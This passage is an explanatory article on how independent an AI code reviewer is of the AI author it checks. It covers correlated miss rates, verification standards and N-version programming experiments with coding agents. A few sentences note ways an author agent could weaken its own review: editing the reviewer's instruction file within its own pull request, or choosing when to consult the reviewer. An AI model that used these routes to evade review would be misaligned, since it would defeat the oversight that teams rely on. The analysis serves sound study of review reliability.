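# Correlated blind spots when the same AI model family writes and reviews code

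## What it means for an AI reviewer to be independent of the AI author

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a change to a program before it goes into use. AI models now write many such changes, and AI models, often the same ones, review them. A review adds assurance only to the extent that the reviewer finds defects the author missed. If both miss the same defects, the review takes time and money but leaves those defects in place. This is the problem of correlated blind spots, and its severity depends on how independent the reviewer is of the author.

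### Pull requests, coding agents and AI reviewers

Programmers who share a program usually propose changes through a pull request. The writer works on a separate line of development, called a branch, and then asks to merge it into the main one. *About pull requests*, a help page from the code-hosting platform GitHub, lists what a pull request contains: a description and discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automated tests, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The owners of the repository, which holds all the program's files, can require one or more approvals before anyone merges.

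A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. GitHub describes the agent's work as a loop in which it assesses the task, drafts a plan, writes the code, tests it and repeats these steps if necessary. In GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), the agent does this in the background, then opens a pull request and requests a review. The model that writes the change is the author model, and the model that inspects it is the reviewer model.

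The input to a reviewer model varies a good deal. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained for its coding product Codex. They report that most early systems supplied only the diff and sometimes a little surrounding code. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 model the repository and let it execute code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer may also see the original request. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes connections to issue trackers and documentation that can supply it.

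By default, the AI reviewers from GitHub and from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, comment on particular lines and neither approve nor block the change. Both can also produce corrected code. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a new setting, off by default, that lets administrators count the AI reviewer's approval toward the required number. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full reviews to pull requests that Copilot's own agent opens, so Copilot can both write and review a change. GitHub's *Reviewing Copilot's changes* explains that a person who asks Copilot to write a pull request cannot supply one of its required approvals. This rule depends on which person asked for the change, regardless of which model wrote it.

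One AI "reviewer" may involve many model calls. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* that Copilot's most expensive review setting runs eight agents and merges their findings. The agents do not necessarily use different models.

### Blind spots and chance misses

Suppose a requirement reads: "An invoice becomes overdue when its due date ends for the customer." An author model writes this function:

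```python
from datetime import datetime, timezone

def is_overdue(due_date):
    return datetime.now(timezone.utc).date() > due_date
```

The function compares the due date with today's date in UTC. Los Angeles is eight hours behind UTC in January, so the UTC date changes at 4 p.m. there, and an invoice due on the 10th becomes overdue eight hours early. The author model missed the words "for the customer" and followed the common advice to keep server times in UTC. A reviewer model with the same tendency will interpret the requirement the same way and approve the code, and may even praise the explicit time zone.

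If the reviewer model approves this function in ten separate reviews, it has a blind spot, a kind of defect that it systematically misses, and repeating the review is unlikely to help. Other misses are due to chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. If the author model had typed `>=` instead of `>`, making every invoice overdue a day too soon, and the reviewer model reported the error in eight runs out of ten, the other two runs would be chance misses, and one more run would probably catch the error.

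Blind spots are a matter of degree, since a model might notice a time-zone fault once in fifty runs. They also depend on the instructions, and the same model could notice the fault immediately if the prompt mentions time zones. A reviewer's blind spot does harm only when the author model makes the mistake that the reviewer misses. A shared origin makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

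### What author and reviewer can share

Five things can carry a mistake from the writing of a change into its review:

- the conversation in which the author model planned and explained the work;
- the written requirement, with any ambiguity in it;
- the weights, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a model responds;
- the training data;
- the vendor's training methods, including the automated checks that rewarded the model for some code and penalised it for other code.

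Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. Training does not penalize the author model for defects that these checks miss, so it does not tend to remove them. If the reviewer learned from similar checks, it may miss the same defects.

The usual arrangements remove different items from the list.

| Arrangement | Conversation | Requirement | Weights | Training data and methods |
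|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author model checks its work in the same conversation | shared | shared | shared | shared |
| Same model, new session, given the task and the diff | separate | shared | shared | shared |
| Same model, new session, given the diff alone | separate | withheld | shared | shared |
| Another model of the same family, given the task and the diff | separate | shared | different | probably much in common |
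| Another vendor's model, given the task and the diff | separate | shared | different | overlap unknown |

A model family here means the models of one developer that share a lineage, such as successive or differently sized versions.

**Independence of context** means that the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the code. Fresh-session review provides this by having the same model inspect the change in a new conversation. In *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, a user tells an agent that a program's cache, its store of saved results, leaks entries between customers, and asks it to fix the key under which the program files them. The agent edits the code, adds a test, sees all tests pass and declares the fix correct. The slides give two reasons to distrust that verdict: the agent's diagnosis anchors its second look, and any blind spot of its model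 family applies again. A new session deals with the anchoring, but only partly if the reviewer sees the author's explanation in the pull request description or code comments. A reviewer of the invoice function that first reads "uses UTC so the result is correct everywhere" has received the author's diagnosis before examining the code.

**Independence of information** concerns what the reviewer is told about the problem. A reviewer that works from the customer's original request can notice that the author's summary left something out. A reviewer that receives only the diff cannot be misled by a badly worded requirement, but it also cannot know that the customer's time zone matters. Withholding information therefore removes one source of shared error, but it also prevents the reviewer from finding defects that only that information would reveal.

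**Independence of model** means that the reviewer and the author have different weights, and cross-model review usually seeks this by using another vendor's model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) distinguishes context, temporal, structural and model independence, but cautions that a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. The extent to which two vendors' models make the same errors has to be measured.

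**Independence of method** comes from running the code instead of only reading it. Anyone who runs the invoice function with the clock set to five in the afternoon in Los Angeles sees the wrong answer, even if they thought the code was correct. But somebody has to think of that input, and if the reviewer model chooses the inputs, the habits that affect how it reads code also affect what it tests. Anthropic's review service shows another limit. Its agents first propose possible defects, and a later step checks these against the code's actual behaviour to filter out false alarms. Because that step only checks proposed defects, it can't find one that no agent suspected.

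### Independence in verification standards

Engineers of critical software had to define independence long before AI wrote any code. In the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation (checking that software conforms to its requirements and serves its intended use), IEEE (2005), the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, distinguishes three parameters:

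- *Technical independence* requires people who took no part in the development, and who form their own understanding of the problem and of the proposed solution. They should also use their own test and analysis tools.
- *Managerial independence* puts the checking in a separate organisation, which decides what to examine, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' permission.
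- *Financial independence* puts the budget for checking under the control of someone outside the development organisation.

IEEE (2025) lists a 2024 edition as the active standard. The three parameters remain in official use at NASA, whose handbook page on independent verification and validation, *IV&V Surveillance*, quotes them from the agency's software assurance standard.

IEEE grades five arrangements by how fully they meet the three parameters. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation does the checking and meets all three. Regulations generally require this form where a failure could kill people. In the "internal" form, the developer's own staff do the checking, preferably people who did not write the code. IEEE objects that they may overlook an error through the "same assumptions or development environment that masked the error from the developers". The "embedded" form ranks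 lowest, because the checkers work beside the developers and attend the same meetings. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a National Academies report on the Space Shuttle's software, says this form "can only barely be thought of as independent".

A second call to the same model can meet part of the technical condition. The new session took no part in writing the code, and if it receives the requirement instead of the author's explanation, it forms its own interpretation. But it uses the same weights as the author, so the two share assumptions about as closely as any author and reviewer can. The nearest human counterpart is the internal form of independence.

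IEEE's rule on tools lets developers and checkers share a compiler or simulator where a separate one would cost too much, provided that the checkers first test the shared tool to make sure it does not hide errors. Off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use are exempt from this test. If the model counts as a shared tool, the standard would allow it to both write and review code after somebody has measured which errors it masks. The exemption would seldom apply, because vendors replace their models every few months.

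Managerial independence depends on how the review is set up, and changing the reviewer's vendor does not improve it. If an administrator has every change reviewed automatically, the author model cannot decide whether its work is reviewed. Other set-ups give the author model some control. GitHub's Rubber Duck feature uses a reviewer from another vendor, but the author's agent normally decides when to consult it, and GitHub designed the agent to do so sparingly. Claude can likewise start Anthropic's local review command on its own. Copilot's reviewer takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, so an agent that edits the instruction file in its own pull request also changes its reviewer's instructions.

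The financial condition is the easiest for a second call to meet, since anyone outside the development team can hold the budget, but it can still fail in practice. Anthropic puts the average cost of a review by its service at $15 to $25. Once an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, the service skips the review and posts a notice that doesn't block the merge.

### Two opposing intuitions

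Many engineers feel that a model cannot see its own mistakes. In *AI Code Review*, Gupta (2025), a co-founder of Greptile, which sells an AI reviewer, concedes that it "seems silly" to have one Claude model write code and then expect the same model to find the bugs. In its case for Rubber Duck, GitHub explains that a model reviewing its own work brings "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". If a model once interpreted "for the customer" as UTC, it will probably do so again when given the same sentence. NASA makes a related point about people, that development teams cannot be completely objective about their own work. But NASA attributes this partly to attachment to the product and discomfort at being wrong, and those reasons apply poorly to a new session with no record of having written the code.

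Gupta argues that a model can still review its own code with fresh eyes, because each call starts with no memory of the last. A reviewing product also retrieves different files and follows different steps than a writing product does. Human colleagues are less independent than they seem, since they have similar brains, similar training and the same employer. Gupta reports that a Claude Sonnet model found 32 of the 209 bugs in the hard category of Greptile's benchmark, while none of the company's engineers found more than about seven. The model still missed 177 bugs, and the comparison does not isolate bugs that the same model had written.

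Trębacz and colleagues add that spotting an error can be easier than avoiding it, because a model must search widely among possible designs to write a correct change but needs to suspect and confirm only one fault to refute it. Their author and reviewer are "the same underlying model with different tasks", and the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. So the model does find faults in its own family's work. However, these percentages cover only the comments it made, so they don't measure the faults it missed because of a blind spot.

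A second experiment comes closer to measuring what the reviewer misses. The OpenAI team took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then measured how many the current reviewer recovered as they reduced its compute. Even with a small fraction of the compute the author model had used, the reviewer recovered a large share of the serious problems. Recovery was consistently lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as compute was reduced. This gives some support to the first intuition, although the team mainly argues for the second. The experiment probably understates the difficulty, because the test set could not include defects that the earlier reviewer had overlooked.

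The two intuitions are compatible because they concern different defects. A slip made late in a long session, or a wrong diagnosis that the author model kept defending, comes from the conversation, and a new session removes that cause. The misread time zone comes from the weights, which a new session doesn't change. The value of a fresh-session review therefore depends on what share of the code's defects comes from each source.

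## How the chance of a missed defect depends on correlation

If two reviewers each miss 40% of the defects in the same code, and their misses are independent, 16% of the defects escape both (0.4 × 0.4). Positive correlation between their misses raises this figure, to as much as 40% when both miss the same defects.

### Two reviewers with the same miss rate

Let each reviewer miss a randomly chosen defect with probability p, and write 1 for a miss and 0 for a find. The correlation between two such records is called the phi coefficient, φ. It takes the amount by which joint misses exceed p², the rate expected under independence, and divides it by p(1 − p), the variance of one reviewer's record. Rearranging this definition gives the joint miss rate:

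P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

If each of two reviewers misses a defect with probability p = 0.4, and their misses have correlation φ, both miss it with probability 0.16 + 0.24φ. Together they miss 16% of defects at φ = 0, 28% at φ = 0.5 and 40% at φ = 1, where the second reviewer adds nothing. Dividing these rates by p gives the second reviewer's miss rate on defects the first missed, which is 40%, 70% and 100%. The second reviewer's miss rate over all defects is 40% in every case, so a benchmark that scores reviewers separately would give the same result for all three.

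A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for AI models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of AI judges from the same family and 0.34 between those of judges from different families. If the errors of code reviewers with a 40% miss rate were equally correlated, two reviewers from the same family would both miss 29% of defects, and two from different families would both miss 24%.

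When the reviewers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss a defect is p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]. φ cannot reach 1 here, because the two reviewers cannot jointly miss more defects than the better one misses alone. For miss rates of 20% and 40%, the maximum φ is about 0.61. At that value, the weaker reviewer catches nothing that the stronger one missed, while the stronger one catches half of what the weaker one missed. Adding the weaker reviewer can therefore catch no extra defects even when φ is well below 1.

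### Uneven difficulty

Two reviewers can make correlated errors without any contact or common training. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for systems in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority of the outputs. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. For a fixed x, two programs drawn at random both fail with probability θ(x)². Inputs vary in use, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

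P(both fail) = (Eθ)² + Var(θ)

Here E stands for the average over inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes failures correlated. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins.

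The gap can be much larger for reliable programs. For a hypothetical population where no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a voting system needs seventeen versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion. Under the independence assumption, it would need only five. Experiments also show more coincident failures than independence predicts. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents and counted 429 such failures, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

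Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same algebra to the search for faults. In their version, θ(i) is the chance that a given method of review misses fault i. A reviewer that misses half of all defects 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time has an average miss rate of 40%. Two separate runs would both miss ½(0.1² + 0.7²), or 25%, of defects, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. This is because seven-eighths of the defects missed by one run are of the harder kind, so a second run misses 62.5% of the defects the first run missed. The variance of θ is 0.09, which corresponds to φ = 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

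The effect of further runs depends on how the difficulty is distributed. Each reviewer in this table misses 40% of defects on a single run, and a defect escapes only if every run misses it.

| Reviewer's miss rate by kind of defect | φ between runs | Two runs | Five runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on all defects | 0 | 16% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10% on half, 70% on half | 0.375 | 25% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
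| 0% on three-sevenths, 70% on the rest | 0.5 | 28% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% on three-quarters, 100% on the rest | 0.5 | 28% | 25% | 25% |

The last reviewer has a complete blind spot for a quarter of the defects. Repeating its review quickly catches the other defects it missed by chance, but further repeats find nothing more. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives the corresponding floor for AI critics in general: the error rate after review cannot fall below the original error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the critics' family cannot detect. Adding more critics from that family does not lower the floor, but new evidence, tools or human expertise can.

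The last two reviewers in the table have the same miss rate and the same φ, yet after ten runs one misses 1.6% of defects and the other 25%. Those two figures determine how often two runs both miss a defect, but not how often five or ten runs all miss it. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe coincident failures, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input.

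A team may act on a defect only when a majority of runs report it. This suppresses false alarms, but it can also discard a hard defect that only one run noticed. With the reviewer that misses half of the defects 70% of the time, a majority of three runs misses 41% of all defects and a majority of five misses 42%, both worse than a single run. If the runs missed defects independently, the figures would fall to 35% and 32%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely whenever θ is above one half.

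Their result also makes any measured correlation harder to interpret, because two models may fail together either because they share an origin or because the task is hard for all models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compare the observed overlap between two programs' failures with the overlap expected by chance. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. Since that baseline treats all tests as equally hard, they analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

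*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much of the correlation between models' errors comes from item difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged the logical relationship between pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The average φ between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. This preserved the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models, and the average φ fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the correlation in this task. Models may still share difficulties that human disagreement doesn't reveal, and for a team choosing a reviewer, those are just as harmful as a common origin.

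### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A covariance then replaces the variance:

P(both fail) = Eθ_A × Eθ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. Suppose reviewer A misses half of the defects 10% of the time and the rest 70% of the time, while reviewer B has the opposite weaknesses. Each misses 40% of defects overall, but both miss the same defect only 7% of the time, less than half the 16% that independence predicts.

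Data from railway signalling show both a positive and a negative covariance. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues used an experiment in which students looked for eight planted defects in each of two simulated signalling programs. After exclusions, 27 students had read the code and 36 had tested it. In one program, 94% of the testers missed a defect that only 15% of the readers missed, while 81% of the readers missed another that only 28% of the testers missed. From the miss rates for each defect, the researchers calculated what pairs of checks would leave behind:

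| Pair of checks | Defects left in program 1 | Defects left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| Reading once and testing once | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Reading once and testing once, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair is less likely to miss a defect than independence would predict in program 2, and slightly more likely in program 1. In both programs it misses less than either method applied twice, so using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. These results were calculated from sixteen planted defects and separate groups of students, rather than by counting what actual pairs missed.

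Littlewood and colleagues also proved that mixing two methods is always at least as good as using one of them twice, provided that each method leaves equally many faults when applied twice. Without that condition, adding a weaker but more independent reviewer can leave more defects than running the stronger one again. Suppose a strong reviewer misses 20% of defects and two of its runs correlate at 0.3. Running it twice leaves 8.8% of defects, while pairing it with a completely independent reviewer that misses 60% leaves 12%. A team that brings in another vendor's weaker model for the sake of independence could therefore miss more defects.

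Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. They expected the difficulty patterns of two methods to be positively related in most cases. They also stress that the theorems describe averages over many possible programs. A particular pair may do much better or worse than the average, so engineers still have to measure the pair they have.

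### Defects that the author makes and the reviewer misses

Overlap between reviewers describes how far they miss the same defects in a fixed set. A team with a single AI reviewer needs the conditional miss rate instead, which is the chance that the reviewer misses a defect given that the author model made it. Either can be high while the other is low, although discussions of correlated errors often treat them as the same quantity. Two runs of one model may miss exactly the same defects and still find 90% of those made by another vendor's author model. Conversely, two reviewers may each miss 70% of a particular author model's defects but do so independently, in which case 49% would get past both.

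The chance that a reviewer misses a defect depends on the author, because the author determines the mix of defects. A reviewer that misses 10% of easy defects and 70% of hard ones will miss 40% overall if the author makes both kinds equally often. If four-fifths of the author's defects are hard, the same reviewer will miss 58%. A shared blind spot raises the miss rate in this way when the author tends to make the mistakes that the reviewer tends to overlook. A reviewer's score on planted defects or human bugs may therefore not predict how well it reviews code written by its own model family.

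In this example, 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and the team merges only what the reviewer approves.

| | No review | Reviewer misses 40 of 100 | Reviewer misses 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes merged | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Sound changes merged | 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Faulty share of merged changes | 10% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Flagged changes that are really faulty | – | 60 of 150 | 30 of 120 |

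The reviewer that shares more of the author's blind spots still stops 30 faulty changes. But its approval lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8%, and 75% of its alarms are false, compared with 60% for the other reviewer.

An approval multiplies the odds of a fault by the miss rate divided by the share of sound changes that the reviewer approves. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the multiplier is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 for the reviewer with a 40% miss rate and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for the one with a 70% miss rate. At a miss rate of 90%, a reviewer would approve faulty and sound changes equally often, so the multiplier would be 1 and its approval would carry no information. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which tested 37 models as solvers and checkers, attributes the low gains from checking by the same model or family to how often such checkers accept wrong answers.

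### What remains after the author checks its own draft

Coding agents usually test and revise their work before they open a pull request. This removes the defects that the author model can detect. Suppose a draft contains 100 easy defects, which the model misses 10% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it misses 70% of the time. One check by the author model leaves 10 easy defects and 70 hard ones, which raises the hard share from half to seven-eighths.

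A fresh-session review by the same model then misses 1 of the easy defects and 49 of the hard ones, or 50 out of 80. At the model's 40% miss rate on unchecked drafts, it would have missed only 32. The remaining 50 defects are almost all hard, and the next run misses 69% of them. With further runs, the miss rate approaches 70%, the model's miss rate on hard defects. If the model always misses some of these defects, the rate approaches 100% instead.

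The calculation assumes that the new session is as likely to miss each defect as the author's own check. That is too pessimistic for defects that the author missed because of the conversation.

A reviewer whose weaknesses differ from the author's misses fewer of the same 80 defects. If it misses 40% of both easy and hard defects, it misses 32. If it has the opposite weaknesses, missing 70% of the easy defects and 10% of the hard ones, it misses 14. On unchecked drafts, all three reviewers would have missed 40% of the defects. A fair comparison of reviewers therefore has to use code that the author has already checked.

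Checking can also make the faults left in different programs more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this trade-off for redundant systems, where debugging improves each version but may make the versions less diverse.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise a panel of correlated judges by the number of independent judges it is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller set of independent ones. The formula now common for AI judges comes from survey statistics. If each of n votes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average vote has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

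m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five votes at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even 100 votes are equivalent to slightly less than two. Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and a larger panel of the same kind could not exceed 2.6. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* are equivalent to about 2.6.

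The formula assumes that the votes have equal variance, that all pairs are about equally correlated and that each vote has the same weight. Kohli tested the equal-correlation assumption with a calculation that does not need it and got nearly the same answer, 2.16 against 2.18. The assumption is less safe for a panel that mixes several prompts to one model with models from other families, because an average ρ does not show which votes are redundant.

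Even where the assumptions hold, the effective number measures how precise an average is, not how accurate it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn that their ten judges' effective number of 3.5 does not predict how often the majority is right. In one of their comparisons, a panel of three leading models from different vendors had an effective number of 1.4, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models had a higher effective number, 3.8, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time.

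The answer also depends on which property of the panel the researcher matches. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on three language tasks. The panel was worth about two votes when they counted right and wrong answers. It was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 when they matched how closely its spread of labels followed that of human annotators, and between 4.2 and 6.5 when they matched the diversity of its errors.

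The effective number is most useful for preventing false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 items from one category of questions and ran two statistical tests on each sample. One test treated every judge's vote as a separate observation, and the other counted each item once. In 28% of the samples, only the first test found a significant difference.

The effective number of independent reviewers is a poor guide to how many defects a group will miss. Five reviewers with a 40% miss rate and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.67 independent ones by this measure, which would imply that all five miss 0.4 to the power 1.67, or 22%, of defects. With the same miss rate and correlation, they all miss 9.6% of defects if they miss some kinds 70% of the time and never miss the others, but 25% if a quarter of the defects lie in a complete blind spot. To find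 out which case applies, a team has to run all five reviewers on known defects and count the ones that none of them reports.

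## Experiments on whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee analysed a majority vote among separately written programs, an arrangement engineers call N-version programming. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs in the wing-flap controls of the A310, and Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. The benefit depends on how independently the versions fail. Researchers have measured this in programs written by students and, more recently, by AI models. Their results matter for code review because two models that write the same wrong program probably share the misunderstanding behind it.

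### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave 27 students at two American universities the specification for a simple anti-missile system and fifteen worked examples. Working separately, each student wrote a program that reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each student so that no single set would filter out a fault shared by many programs.

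Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Attendance at the same university does not explain the shared failures, because every common fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities.

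The programs had 45 known faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specification required programs to compare numbers to only six significant digits, so the results differed in borderline cases. Other students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

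Programs can also fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes and found that some special inputs are hard to handle correctly in several parts of the solution, so two programs can each get a different part wrong and both fail.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using programs developed by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended. They also cited a study in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail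 together. They attributed this to people who write tests tending to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If so, the faults that survive an author's own testing are disproportionately ones that a second person would also make.

### The same specification given to coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification and the fifteen examples to five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. They tested 69 combinations of tool, model and language, using 23 models and three programming languages, and each combination wrote one program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never delivered the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

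In the million-input trial, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Ron and colleagues observed 429 joint failures, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio understates how alike the faulty programs are, because one poor Python program failed 10,469 times, and its expected chance overlaps with the others make up about three-quarters of the 115. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with five expected under independence.

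They also calculated the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs. This is possible only when both programs failed at least once.

| | Same tool | Different tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which both programs failed at least once | 52 | 158 |
| Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs | 34 (65%) | 87 (55%) |
| Pairs with zero or negative correlation | 6 (12%) | 50 (32%) |

Programs written with the same tool did not necessarily come from the same model, but four of the five tools ran only one vendor's models, so comparing tools roughly amounts to comparing vendors. The share of pairs with no positive correlation was nearly three times as high for different tools as for the same tool, but more than half of the pairs from different tools still failed identically.

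Most of these identical pairs come from one large group. The published counts imply that sixteen programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, and that two others failed on those inputs and some others. The group includes programs in all three languages, so using a different language did not prevent the fault.

The table leaves out programs that never failed, which include all eleven accepted Codex programs. Comparing any of these with a faulty program from another vendor would have exposed all of that program's failures in the trial. For this specification, a team would have gained most from a second model that got the problem right, and next most from one that got it wrong in a different way, though only a minority of models did the latter.

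### The enclosing-circle mistake

The largest group of faults concerned conditions 9 and 14, which involve three radar points and a circle of a given radius. Condition 9 is true if at least one set of three points in the list, with fixed numbers of other points between them, cannot fit inside or on the circle.

The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points and compare its radius with the given one. If every angle of the triangle is below 90 degrees, the smallest circle is the circumcircle, which passes through all three corners. If one angle is above 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. Many of the agents used the circumcircle for every triangle, even though it is larger than necessary when one angle is above 90 degrees.

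Take the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2), with a given radius of 4.5:

1. The longest side has length 8, so the smallest enclosing circle has its centre at (4, 0) and a radius of 4. The points fit, and this triangle does not make the condition true.
2. The circumcircle has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5.
3. A faulty program compares 5 with 4.5, concludes that the points do not fit and reports the condition as true.

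A Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes this mistake after a sensible-looking check that no two points are further apart than twice the given radius. In the example, the greatest distance is 8 and the limit is 9, so the points pass the check and the program computes the circumcircle.

The mistake seldom changes the output, because it matters only when the given radius lies between the radii of the two circles and every other set of points fits. If another set didn't fit, the condition would be true anyway. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. Most such programs therefore pass the acceptance tests, and a reviewer who ran a few hundred random inputs would probably miss the fault too. Trying a flat triangle with a suitable radius would reveal it at once.

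Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is doubtful for the circle conditions, because the specification is clear that the program must check whether the points can lie within or on a circle of the given radius. The agents got the geometry wrong. Knight and Leveson likewise concluded that none of the common faults in their experiment came from an ambiguous requirement.

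The conditions on angles are a better example of a weak specification. The text allows a programmer to measure an angle in either direction, and the two measurements are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers near the threshold after rounding. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason, much as those of students who compared cosines had forty years earlier. A clearer requirement would prevent the angle fault in any author's code, but not a fault that comes from wrongly assuming the circumcircle is always the smallest circle.

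### The gain from a vote among three programs

Ron and colleagues also calculated how every possible set of three programs would perform under majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%.

Much of this improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for more than half of the 387. Voting did not help against the common fault, because any set that included two of the eighteen programs in the large group still failed on all 419 inputs. Such sets made up 31% of the total. The students' programs benefited more from voting. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for sets of three, a seventeen-fold reduction compared with the agents' threefold one.

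These figures depend on the choice of test inputs. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes rerunning four of the agents' programs on radar points that were closer together. The failure rate rose in three of them, by up to 3.9 times. The experiment also included only one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so it cannot separate a model's habitual mistakes from chance mistakes in a single run.

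### Contest problems and twelve models

An experiment with one specification and one dominant fault cannot show how common such overlap is. Nogueira and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, each with a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three kinds of prompt, making five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases per problem, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

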